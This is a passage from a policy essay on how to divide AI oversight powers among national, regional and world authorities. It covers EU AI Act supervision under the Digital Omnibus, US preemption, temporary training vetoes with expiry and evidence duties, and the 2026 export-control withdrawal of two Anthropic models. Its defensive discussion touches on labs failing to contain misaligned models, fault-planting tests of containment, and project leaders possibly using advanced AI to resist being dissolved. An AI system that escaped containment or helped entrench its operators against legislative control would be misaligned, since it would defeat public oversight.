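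The option to centralize later is valuable only if the government gets a warning and has time to act on it. It is worth nothing if the first clear sign that labs cannot contain their models is a catastrophe. Supporters of an immediate national project therefore have to argue that no usable warning would come. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence against this, because they did little damage and led to disclosures, outside reviews and demands for stricter laws. They do not show that the next warning will be as mild, or that a government could organize a project quickly enough in response.

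## Subsidiarity: which level of authority should hold each power

After weighing a training veto against a national project, we still have to decide who should hold the veto. It could belong to California, the United States or a treaty organization, and the choice affects both how well the veto works and how much power it concentrates. Under subsidiarity, a power moves up only if lower levels fall short and the higher one would do better. The power therefore stays with a national regulator that is failing if a world body would fail too, or with one that already does the job well enough, even if a world body would do it slightly better.

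The EU treaty lets the Union act only "in so far as" these conditions hold, so the Union can take on part of a task and leave the rest to member states. An analyst should therefore apply the conditions to each function separately.

### Five functions and five levels

The table shows one way to divide five functions among levels of authority. The aim is still to prevent a catastrophe from a misaligned model in use inside a lab, except in the last row, which covers models already on sale.

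| Function | Developer | State or province | Nation | Region, such as the EU | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Chooses its methods | May demand more | May demand more | Sets a binding minimum for its members | Agrees on a minimum |
| Inspecting | Opens its records | Helps with local access | Inspects, if it has the experts | Inspects for smaller countries | Checks that countries inspect |
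| Sharing incident data | Reports | Receives warnings | Collects reports and removes secrets | Pools its members' reports | Circulates the lessons |
| Blocking a training run | Can stop its own | No role | Holds the veto | Acts if a member refuses to | Agrees on criteria |
| Stopping a deployed model | Acts first | Stops its own agencies' use | Orders a stop in its market | Orders a stop in the common market | Passes on warnings |

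Developers should not set the level of protection, because they profit from a risky model while other people bear most of the harm. A state law can reach several of the leading labs, as California's SB 53 does, but the people a catastrophe would hurt mostly live elsewhere and can't vote in California. The minimum level of protection should therefore be set by the highest level of authority that can agree on one and enforce it. Developers should still choose their own methods of meeting it, partly because labs that use different methods are less likely to fail in the same way.

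Inspectors have to enter buildings, copy records and question staff, which usually requires national law and sometimes the national police. They also need rare expertise, and a small country may not be able to hire enough experts, though a large one with several labs can. If each of the EU's 27 member states hired ten specialists, they would need 270 in total, many of them in countries with no major lab to inspect. A world body could limit itself to checking that countries carry out their inspections, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks what countries declare about their nuclear material.

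The case for sending information to the highest level of authority is strongest for incident data. Suppose one kind of near-disaster happens at each lab about once in twenty years. A single lab would learn very little from its own experience, but ten similar labs together would see a case about every two years. Sharing the lessons also takes no decisions away from anyone. The main risk is leaking trade secrets or details that would help attackers, so a national authority should remove these before passing the data on.

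The power to block a training run should normally stay with national authorities. Whoever blocks a run may need a court order to shut down a data center, and has to know the lab well. A world veto would spread a single mistake, or a single abuse of power, to every country. Giving several levels a veto can catch more dangerous runs, but it can also block more safe ones. Suppose a national, a regional and a world authority each miss 30 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly block 10 percent of safe ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 2.7 percent of dangerous runs but block 27 percent of safe ones. If they all rely on the same inspectors' report, they will mostly make the same mistakes, and the extra vetoes will add delay but little safety.

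When a model is already on sale, speed matters most. The developer can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, so it should have the first duty to act. A national authority that sees harm should be able to order the model stopped in its own market right away, and a regional authority can then extend or lift the order. None of them can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

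### Cross-border harm and countries that refuse to regulate

A government that pays the full cost of a safety rule but gets only part of the benefit will tend to regulate too little. Suppose ten countries have one lab each, and a catastrophe at any lab would do $100 billion in damage, split equally among the countries. A safety control costs each country $20 million a year and lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe at its lab by 0.05 percentage points. This prevents an average of $50 million in damage a year, but only $5 million of that is at home, so no country would gain by adopting the control alone. If all ten adopt it, each pays $20 million a year and avoids an average of $50 million in damage.

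This argument works even under a very restrictive view of when to centralize. *Subsidiarity in Global Governance* (Jachtenfuchs and Krisch, 2016) describes models of fiscal federalism, an economic theory of how to divide tasks between levels of government. Under these models, central measures are justified only if they address harm that crosses borders and leave no member worse off. In the example, every country ends up $30 million better off.

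A country that refuses to regulate can undo much of what the others achieve. Suppose the control lowers each lab's yearly risk from 0.55 to 0.05 in a thousand, so the ten labs' combined yearly risk is 0.5 in a thousand. If a country with one lab refuses to require the control, the total doubles to 1 in a thousand, which is no longer below the limit. If a second lab then moves there to escape the rule, the total rises to 1.5 in a thousand.

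Moving a power to a higher authority helps only if that authority can bind a country that refuses to cooperate. The European Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice, but a world treaty binds only the countries that join it. A world regulator might therefore do no better than national ones against a country that stays out. Member countries could put pressure on that country through trade or chip exports, but they could also do this without a world regulator.

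Spillovers and refusals are the strongest grounds for moving a power to a higher level of authority, but neither requires countries to develop AI together. In the example, the ten labs meet the limit by following the same rule, whoever owns them. A joint project among the willing countries would not bind the country that refuses. Supporters of such a project need a further argument, such as that no lab would obey the rule however closely inspectors watched it, or that ten projects are too many even if each obeys. If there are too many projects, countries might still need only to agree on fewer licenses.

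### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's subsidiarity clause is a single sentence in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of reasons that open an EU law. The clause, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 176 Principle of subsidiarity and principle of proportionality*, states that member states cannot sufficiently achieve the Act's objective and that the EU can better achieve it. It gives no evidence for either claim and does not consider the Act's functions separately.

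The objective in the clause includes a better internal market as well as safety, rights and innovation. Only the Union can give 27 countries the same rules, so making uniform rules the aim nearly settles in advance which level should act. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch see this as a weakness of the treaty, because its wording presupposes agreement on the goal and the central institutions may ultimately decide what the goal is.

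The Act divides supervision between the Commission, which works through its AI Office, and national authorities. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National authorities were to supervise most systems that companies build on these models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved more of this supervision to the AI Office.

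The Omnibus became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which dates from July 8 and entered into force on July 27. Many of the duties the AI Office will enforce do not apply yet, because the regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on a model from another company in the same group. It also has sole charge of AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions to the first rule cover areas where national bodies already have specialized supervisors or sensitive duties, namely critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, financial institutions, the courts, and regulated products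 such as medical devices.

If a company sells a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company, but national authorities supervise the employers who use the tool. If an unrelated startup builds a similar tool on the same model, a national authority supervises the startup, and the AI Office supervises only the model.

The law also divides the work within a single case. The company reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the country where the company is based. The AI Office also informs that authority before an inspection, and can ask it to carry out the inspection instead. If national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may check that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review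 whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

The AI Office can ban or recall a system after notifying the national authorities concerned. A national authority that suspects a violation has to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. This is hard to reconcile with subsidiarity when harm spreads quickly. A better rule would let the national authority suspend the system in its own market until the AI Office decides. Under the Act, no level of authority can veto training runs.

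Lawmakers gave several reasons for moving supervision to the AI Office: coherence, clarity, effectiveness, the wide reach of these systems, and the Commission's existing role in supervising large platforms. There is a sensible case for the move when one company makes both the model and the product, because otherwise two supervisors would have to investigate the same company, and one of them might never be able to examine the model's inner workings. But none of these reasons shows that national authorities can't do enough, because they all concern whether the AI Office can do better.

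The best evidence on that point is a report that many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. It comes from the head of TIC Council, which represents companies that assess compliance with the Act (Euronews, 2025). The Omnibus also mentions these delays, but as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A missed deadline may show that a country is unable to do the job, or only that it is slow. Lawmakers gave companies at least another year to prepare, and they could also have given national authorities more time and expert help.

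The Commission's original case for its proposal was even weaker. In its explanatory memorandum, which Estonia's Government Office (Riigikantselei) filed under *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), the Commission spent two sentences on subsidiarity, arguing that the Union has to amend the AI Act because the Union adopted it. An amendment does have to take the form of Union law, but this reasoning would justify any amendment, including one that abolished the national authorities. None of the 47 recitals in the final law applies the two conditions either.

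The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Yet leaving supervision with national authorities and letting several small countries share one authority were both obvious options. The Commission listed "centralising oversight" among the main changes and estimated that its new tasks would require 53 full-time staff. Niestadt (2026) points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that the Commission's own guidelines call for an impact assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options.

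The Omnibus did move one decision down from the Commission to companies. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for companies' plans to monitor their high-risk systems after sale. The Commission will now publish guidance and a voluntary template, so companies can fit the plan to their own organization.

### States or persons

People who invoke subsidiarity disagree about whom it protects. The political philosopher Andreas Føllesdal distinguishes a state-centered reading, in which subsidiarity protects the powers of governments, from a person-centered one, in which power should be arranged to best serve individuals. In a 1998 article quoted by Jachtenfuchs and Krisch, he wrote that the apparent consensus on subsidiarity "has been gained only by obfuscation".

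The person-centered reading draws heavily on Catholic social thought. In the encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), Pope Pius XI called it an injustice to give a larger association what smaller ones can do for themselves. The smaller associations include families, unions and other private groups as well as local governments. In this tradition, subsidiarity limits what any government may take over from society.

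The two readings lead to different conclusions about a single national AI project. On the state-centered reading, subsidiarity gives no reason to object to the project, because no power passes to a higher government. On the person-centered reading, the government has taken over work that companies and universities were doing, so it must show that they could not do it safely enough, even with oversight, and that the project would do better. People who worry about concentrated power therefore need the person-centered reading, but EU law mainly uses the state-centered one.

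However, the person-centered reading does not always favor the local level. A government that lets a dangerous lab operate may be exercising its sovereignty, but it is failing the people the lab endangers, at home and abroad. If individuals are what matter, their need for protection can justify action by a higher authority over that government's objections. Such action is harder to justify on the state-centered reading, unless the danger crosses a border.

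Jachtenfuchs and Krisch define subsidiarity as a presumption in favor of the local level that good reasons can overcome, and they distinguish weak and strong versions. Any advantage of acting at a higher level is enough to overcome a weak presumption, while a strong one yields only to exceptional reasons, such as serious harm to outsiders. They consider the EU's version weak because it depends on effectiveness, and higher levels can often deal with shared problems more effectively. Switzerland's constitution is stricter on paper because it gives the federation only tasks that the cantons cannot perform or that require uniform rules, though it is uncertain how much this restrains the federation in practice.

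Jachtenfuchs and Krisch also suggest that the presumption in favor of lower levels can be stronger in some fields than in others. It could also vary across the functions in the table. A weak presumption seems right for incident data, where moving to a higher level has few drawbacks and everyone benefits. A veto over training calls for a strong one. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch see the risk of abuse by higher institutions as a practical reason for a strong presumption, and a world authority that could stop any lab would have a great deal of power to abuse.

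International institutions have traditionally relied on the consent of their member states rather than on subsidiarity. Consent is easy to check, but it doesn't determine which powers an institution should have, and obtaining it can be too slow when circumstances change. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch expect governments to demand subsidiarity as international bodies gain real authority, especially when those bodies start deciding by majority vote. A government with a veto in an AI treaty organization would not need subsidiarity to protect itself, but its citizens still might, since their government could use the organization to impose something their parliament would have rejected.

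Subsidiarity is easiest to apply when an institution's aims are settled. An AI treaty should therefore state the harm it is meant to prevent and the level of protection it requires before it divides up powers.

### Why courts rarely enforce it

The main objection to subsidiarity is that it almost never determines the outcome of a case. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Jachtenfuchs and Krisch cite, counted slightly more than ten real subsidiarity challenges before the EU's Court of Justice in nearly twenty years. The Court appears never to have annulled a Union law for breaching subsidiarity. It also requires little explanation from lawmakers. In 1997 it rejected Germany's complaint that a directive on bank deposit guarantees did not explain how it complied with subsidiarity, holding that the directive did not have to mention the principle expressly. The Omnibus would probably survive a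 similar challenge.

Judges are understandably reluctant to enforce subsidiarity. They tend to see the division of power between levels of authority as a political question, and the criteria are vague. A supreme court is also a central institution, so it may be inclined to favor the center.

Courts can do more when the rule is more precise, as in Germany. The German constitution lets the federation legislate in certain fields only where this is necessary for equivalent living conditions or for legal or economic unity. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch regard this test as the functional equivalent of subsidiarity. In 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a federal allowance for parents who did not send their toddlers to public day care, because the federation had not shown that the allowance was necessary for these purposes. Bavaria then introduced its own allowance.

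National parliaments have had some success enforcing subsidiarity where judges have not. If a third of them object to an EU proposal, the Commission must review it, a procedure called the yellow card. The Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike after twelve parliaments objected, but it kept its proposals after two later yellow cards, in 2013 and 2016. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch also warn against expecting too much of parliaments, because a parliamentary majority rarely opposes its own government.

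A duty to give reasons remains. A protocol to the EU treaties requires each proposal to include a detailed statement on subsidiarity, supported by qualitative and, where possible, quantitative indicators. A government or parliament that objects can then dispute specific claims. The two sentences behind the Omnibus show how little this duty achieves when nobody enforces it. But they also make it easy to see which reasons are missing, and anyone can ask the Commission which national authorities it thought incapable and why it didn't help them.

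An analyst can hold a proposal to a higher standard than the Court does. The proposal's supporters should explain, for each function, what the lower level has tried, what went wrong, and whether more money, staff or time would fix it. For example, if a country lacks inspectors, a regional body could lend it some without taking over the power to inspect.

### Federal preemption in the United States

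In the United States, the dispute is about preemption, where federal law overrides state law. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, discussed above for its licensed private verifiers, would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little against the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

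The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal move of this kind since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC's argument is about who has the legal power to override the states, and Congress has that power regardless of how well the states are doing.

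If subsidiarity applied, supporters of preemption would have a fair case for national standards. AI companies sell across the country, and fifty sets of rules would burden them, especially small developers. California's law also has a gap, since it did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack. But California can close that gap itself, and OpenAI has asked it to.

Congress could set a federal minimum and still let states demand more. Preemption stops them, so its supporters have to show that stricter state rules do harm, for example by conflicting with each other. Their case is weakest if Congress overrides state rules and puts little in their place, because the federal government is then not doing the job better than the states.

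## Temporary powers, review dates and the duty to gather evidence

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would override state AI laws for only three years. A time limit like that can change the result of a proportionality test, because a temporary burden is smaller and evidence gathered in the meantime may settle whether the power is needed. A government that cannot show today that it needs a veto over AI training might still justify having one for two years, provided it uses that time to find out whether outside evaluators would be enough.

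### The duties that follow a law's enactment

The law that closed German schools in 2021 applied only from April 23 to June 30. It set two infection thresholds. At the lower one, 100 weekly infections per 100,000 people, pupils had to alternate between classroom and home, and at the higher one their classrooms closed. Each restriction automatically took effect when infections reached its threshold and lapsed when they fell below it.

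The Federal Constitutional Court accepted at the necessity step that the legislature's forecast was tenable. At the balancing step, it described three things the state must do while such a measure lasts.

The state must gather evidence, and the longer a restriction lasts, the firmer the findings behind it must be. If researchers cannot resolve the uncertainty, the state may keep the restriction. But if the data are missing because the state never authorized anyone to collect them, the interests of the people under the restriction count for more. Even then, the state may not tolerate a great danger to life just because it neglected to look for milder measures.

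It must also reduce the burden. The Court named better ventilation, larger rooms and digital teaching as steps that could make later closures rarer or less harmful. The Court found no failure, partly because the federal government had already given the states €1.5 billion to improve distance learning.

The legislature must also treat its first assessment as provisional. Vaccination had just begun in April 2021, so lawmakers had to expect the case for closing schools to weaken. The legislature must always monitor the situation when the facts are uncertain, but the Court considered a fixed expiry date usually a far better safeguard. The measure then ends unless the legislature passes a new law in public to extend it.

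A court can strike down a law because the state has not gathered enough evidence to justify it. In a judgment on welfare sanctions, the Federal Constitutional Court (2019) held that the longer such rules have been in force, the less the state may rely on assumptions to justify them. The court let the state cut an unemployed person's benefits by 30 percent, but struck down larger cuts because, after almost fifteen years, there was still no good evidence that they worked.

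The schools case also shows how the duty can fail. The judges relied partly on an evaluation that the law required. The expert committee responsible for it, the Sachverständigenausschuss, first met in October 2021, more than three months after the closures had expired. *Evaluation der Rechtsgrundlagen und Maßnahmen der Pandemiepolitik*, its report of June 2022, states that nobody had collected the necessary data during the pandemic and that the committee had too few staff and too little time. The effect of school closures on the spread of the virus remained unresolved, partly because schools had introduced several measures at once. A government that wants to learn what a training veto adds should therefore start measuring before the veto begins and avoid introducing it at the same time as other measures.

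World trade law is stricter about missing evidence. A country may restrict imports provisionally when the science is insufficient, but it must base the measure on the information available, look for the missing evidence, and review the measure within a reasonable time. In *Japan – Agricultural Products* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body applied these conditions to a Japanese rule meant to keep out the codling moth. The rule required exporters to show that their pest treatment worked on each variety of apple, cherry, nectarine or walnut. The United States proposed a milder alternative, testing each kind of fruit once, but the panel rejected it because it was not convinced that this would give Japan the protection it wanted.

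Japan still lost because it lacked sufficient evidence for its rule. It could not rely on the exception for provisional measures because it had never investigated whether varieties differ, although finding out would have been relatively easy. A government with a training veto could lose in the same way, even if the company could not prove that evaluators are enough, because the judges could ask what the government had done to find out.

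### Five choices in drafting a temporary power

An **expiry date** requires whoever wants to keep a power to persuade the legislature again. If supporters of a veto cannot do so, the veto ends without anyone having to sue. But legislatures often renew powers they once called temporary. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set a group of surveillance powers to expire after about four years, and in 2006 Congress made most of them permanent. A useful power can also lapse if lawmakers who agree that it should continue fail to pass a bill in time.

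Lawmakers can decide calmly, in advance, what would justify stricter control at an earlier stage. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top score for adaptability only to countries whose reviews have triggers tied to specific technological advances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a possible sequence in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps need approval. A statute would have to specify what triggers each new phase.

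That is hard to write. Thresholds based on training compute are already going out of date, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that any threshold be changeable. Germany could use infection counts because health offices collected them anyway and schools had no control over them, but AI labs produce most of the numbers themselves. The veto could instead be triggered by an event that shows the milder control has failed, such as a lab going ahead despite an evaluator's written warning. The weakness is that the veto would come too late if ignoring the first warning caused serious harm.

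Someone also needs the power to correct a bad trigger. An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. According to the California Assembly's analysis, lawmakers replaced this with a yearly report to the legislature recommending changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks California can probably keep its law up to date this way because the state passes hundreds of bills a year. But the group's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that amending a federal law can take years even when everyone agrees on the change.

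**A trigger for moving control back.** Officials seldom volunteer to give up a power, so the law should specify when they must. A year without accidents doesn't show whether the authority's veto is still needed, because the veto may have prevented accidents or there may have been none to prevent. Labs might also heed every warning only because the authority could refuse their next training run. Better evidence would come from tests in which evaluators plant faults, such as a hidden internet connection, and count how many each lab finds. These tests would have to continue after the veto ended, because labs could prepare for them and then relax.

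**Published measures of success** let outsiders judge whether a power works. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describes an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench a useless policy and acting late may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, an approach that goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). But the most informative evidence is often the most secret, as in METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for supervising frontier labs, suggests publishing the outcome of each decision and leaving the underlying evidence with the supervisor. The public would then learn how often the supervisor uses its power, but not whether its decisions were right.

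Someone independent should review an authority's veto power, because an authority that reports on its own veto will rarely conclude that it is useless. *Who Can Say No?* would let a supervisor impose only a short emergency stop, which only an independent body could extend. It would also limit terms of office, require a gap before supervisors work for a lab, and require a record of decisions not to act, because unused powers are a familiar failure in banking supervision.

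Such independence has become harder to arrange in the United States. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and ruled that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). But the same day it held that the administration should have let a Federal Reserve official answer the accusations against her before dismissing her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). A new AI reviewer would probably resemble the trade commission more than the Federal Reserve, so a president who wanted to keep the veto could replace a reviewer who recommended ending it.

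### A sample clause for option C

The following draft adds a temporary veto to a system that already has outside evaluators in every large lab. The numbers are illustrative.

> 1. *Emergency stop.* If an evaluator warns in writing that a large developer cannot contain a model, the Authority may stop the model's training or internal use for up to 14 days. Only the Reviewer may extend the stop, by up to 60 days. This power ends five years after the Act takes effect.
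> 2. *Approval.* If the Reviewer extends a stop, or confirms that a large developer ignored such a warning, large developers need the Authority's approval for any training run that they expect to produce a significantly more capable model. The Authority must decide within 30 days. It may refuse or set conditions only if it has written evidence that the developer could not contain the model.
> 3. *Return.* The approval requirement ends early if every large developer finds at least 95 percent of the faults that evaluators plant in two consecutive half-yearly test rounds.
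> 4. *Evidence.* From the day the Act takes effect, the Authority publishes every six months the number of warnings, ignored warnings, stops, refusals and days of delay, and the share of planted faults that developers found. It records the reasons for each decision not to act on a warning.
> 5. *Relief.* The Authority maintains secure test facilities that developers may use at cost.
> 6. *Expiry.* The approval requirement ends 24 months after it begins. Only a new Act, passed after the Reviewer has reported, may renew it.
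> 7. *Reviewer.* The legislature appoints the Reviewer for a single six-year term. For three years before and after that term, the Reviewer may not work for the Authority or a large developer.

The evaluators start work before any approval requirement begins, so the figures in paragraph 4 provide the baseline that the German committee lacked. If labs ignored one warning in five before the requirement and none afterwards, the veto probably made a difference, though with perhaps a dozen warnings a year the figures would be weak evidence. Paragraph 5 is the counterpart of Germany's spending on distance learning. If a lab can rent a safe place to test its models, the Authority has fewer reasons to refuse approval.

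The clause depends heavily on evaluators noticing the danger. The break-ins of 2026 would not have triggered it unless an evaluator had first warned in writing that the lab could not contain its models. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. The Reviewer both triggers the approval requirement and later judges it, so a Reviewer who triggered it by mistake might be slow to admit the error.

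Paragraphs 1 and 7 would need changes in the United States, where Congress cannot itself appoint an official who exercises executive power. A court could extend the stop instead, and the Reviewer could report to Congress.

### Radical optionality

A government can also gather evidence before it restricts anyone. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up the state's ability to regulate later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. They start from four assumptions:

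- AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
- Governments will have to oversee the technology to some degree.
- Building the capacity to do that takes years.

The strategy is radical in its budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5 percent chance that a measure helps would justify the money. The measures themselves are light, and include reports to the government, published safety plans, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits, security standards for model weights, and hiring more experts than the present rules require. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

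In the example, this amounts to option A and much of option B. It does well at the necessity step because hardly any alternative would be less burdensome.

Winter and Bullock also want rules that can change quickly, so they would let an agency define which models are covered, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock oppose sweeping preemption for a similar reason. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a ban on state AI laws would be hard to undo, and Congress might take years to replace those laws with a federal one.

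They take seriously the objection that a capable government may abuse its powers, so they left broader emergency powers off their list. They also suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

Supporters of earlier restriction can reply that waiting closes off options too. Nobody can recall model weights after a thief has copied them, and a lab may use an unreleased model to build a stronger one before the government decides anything. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that creating a new agency could take years. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that it may be too late for a proportionate response if governments start building capacity only when the danger is obvious. They propose starting now, but expert staff with no legal power to stop a training run would still have to wait for the legislature to grant it.

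A dormant power would meet much of this objection. Winter and Bullock favor "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs, and the approval requirement in the sample clause is one. The remaining disagreement is whether to enact such a power today. Passing it early saves time in an emergency but gives officials a tool they may be too eager to use. In a summary of the essay, Bullock (2026) concedes that people confident that restrictions would do more good than harm will think the strategy doesn't go far enough.

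### What a year of delay is worth

Whether to wait depends on what the government might learn, how likely it is to learn it, and what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose it is choosing between a training veto, option C, and a single national project, option D. Treat the invented burdens of 40 and 90 points as yearly, so the project costs an extra 50 points a year. Suppose also that:

- the decision covers ten years, and the government cannot dissolve the project once it exists;
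- there is a 40 percent chance that the veto protects the public as well as the project would;
- if it doesn't, each year without the project costs 100 points in added risk;
- a one-year study would reveal which is true.

| Choice | Cost if the veto is enough (40%) | Cost if it isn't (60%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project now | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Keep the veto for ten years | 0 | 1,000 | 600 |
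| Keep the veto for a year, then decide | 0 | 100 + 450 = 550 | 330 |

Without the study, the project is the better choice. If the study is carried out, waiting a year saves 170 points, more than three years of the project's extra burden, even though the government will probably still end up with the project.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the study is unlikely to give a clear answer. If it gave one only half the time, and the government set up the project whenever the answer was unclear, the expected loss from waiting would be 420 points, 80 less than from acting at once. Waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of a clear answer is above about 6 percent. Without a study, the delay adds 10 points to the expected loss and has no benefit. Likewise, shorter delays, such as the waiting period between models that Amodei has proposed, are worthwhile only if someone uses the time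 to learn something.

Waiting a year might also leave the government unable to set up the project, perhaps because the labs had become too powerful. Waiting would still be better unless the chance of this was above 63 percent.

The estimate of the danger matters more. If the veto leaves an extra risk of catastrophe of 0.2 in a thousand each year, counting that risk as 100 points of harm a year treats a catastrophe as 10,000 times as bad as one year of the project's extra burden. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 40,000 times as bad would count the risk as 400 points a year. The total harm from waiting would then be 510 points, slightly more than from setting up the project immediately. So people who agree about every fact can reasonably disagree about whether to wait.

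### Expiry dates and a single national project

The calculation assumed that the government could not dissolve the project. Supporters may offer an expiry date for the project too. If that worked perfectly, and the study could go ahead while the project was running, the expected loss from starting with the project would be 320 points, made up of 50 for the first year and a 60 percent chance of losing 450 over the other nine. Starting with the project would then be slightly better than starting with the veto.

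But an expiry date is much easier to enforce against a regulator. When its veto expires, developers can start training again the next day. The regulator does not have to cooperate, since a court can refuse to punish a developer for training without approval. Similarly, German pupils could go back to their classrooms because the schools were still there.

Once a single project has absorbed the researchers and the chips, its own staff would have to do much of the work of breaking it up, and they may not want it to end. A reviewer would also depend on them for evidence, with no rival lab to contradict them. By then the government might rely on the project for defense or intelligence. The project's leaders might also have far more capable AI for arguing for an extension than legislators have for examining those arguments. In the worst case, the leaders could ignore the law.

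If there is only an even chance that the government would dissolve the project after an unfavorable review, the expected loss from starting with the project is 410 points instead of 320. Starting with the project would be better than starting with the veto only if the expiry date worked at least 94 percent of the time. Even that threshold is too low, because the study would be harder to carry out once the labs have merged and nobody can observe how well a veto over separate labs works.

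Supporters can point out that governments have opened up monopolies over dangerous technology before. After 1946 the US government had a legal monopoly on nuclear technology, but Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964. However, no expiry date forced Congress to do this, and owning reactors did not make officials better at persuading Congress to keep the monopoly.

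A legislature could make the promise more credible by preserving alternatives to the project. The project could lease its chips instead of buying them, and its researchers could have a right to return to their old companies. A second institution could hold copies of the models and records. A separate agency could control the data centers and shut them down unless the legislature voted to continue. All of these measures would make the project less effective. For example, more copies give thieves more targets. The measures could also fail, because researchers at an idle company soon fall behind and the shutdown works only if the agency's staff obey the legislature rather than the project.

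At the balancing step, a time limit should therefore count for more when more developers could resume training as soon as it expires. Under option C as described, nearly all of them could. If the authority had instead approved only two companies for several years, the others would have lost their researchers and chips by then, and the time limit would count for little more than it does under option D.

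## Three measures of 2026 put through the whole test

Options A to D are invented. This section tests three real measures from 2026, one carried out and two proposed. In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that were already on sale. On November 30, Dario Amodei proposed letting governments block risky training and making companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable AI may become.

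Two standards illustrate the range of possible verdicts. Under a deferential European standard, the authority needs a tenable forecast with some expert support, a less restrictive alternative counts against the measure only if it is clearly as effective, and the authority wins if the balancing is close. Under the strict American standard, the government must prove that any less restrictive measure would be inadequate. A US court would apply that standard only if speech or another specially protected right was at stake, or under a state law like Montana's. The verdicts are analyses, not court rulings, and several depend on evidence that is secret or doesn't exist yet.

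### Release: the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the order instructed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies then had to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered.

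Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The directive covered foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic employees, and the company disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the directive.

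The government cited national security, and ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) ties the ban to cybersecurity. Keeping foreign attackers from using a model that is good at hacking is a legitimate aim in any legal system, if it is the real aim. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions a suspicion that officials were not very frightened by the model and wanted to hurt Anthropic. The administration had been feuding with the company for almost a year, after Anthropic insisted on some safeguards for military uses of Claude. Punishing a company for its views would fail the first step in both systems.

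Officials also restricted OpenAI, a company outside the feud, though more gently, which is some evidence against that suspicion. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government. The administration pressured it to do so, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The directive passes the suitability step, which requires only some contribution to the aim, because an attacker abroad can't use a model that Anthropic has switched off. Its reach was odd, though, because it left American criminals with access until Anthropic shut out everyone, and it took the models away from Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom presumably work on safeguards. It also did nothing to stop a thief from copying the weights.

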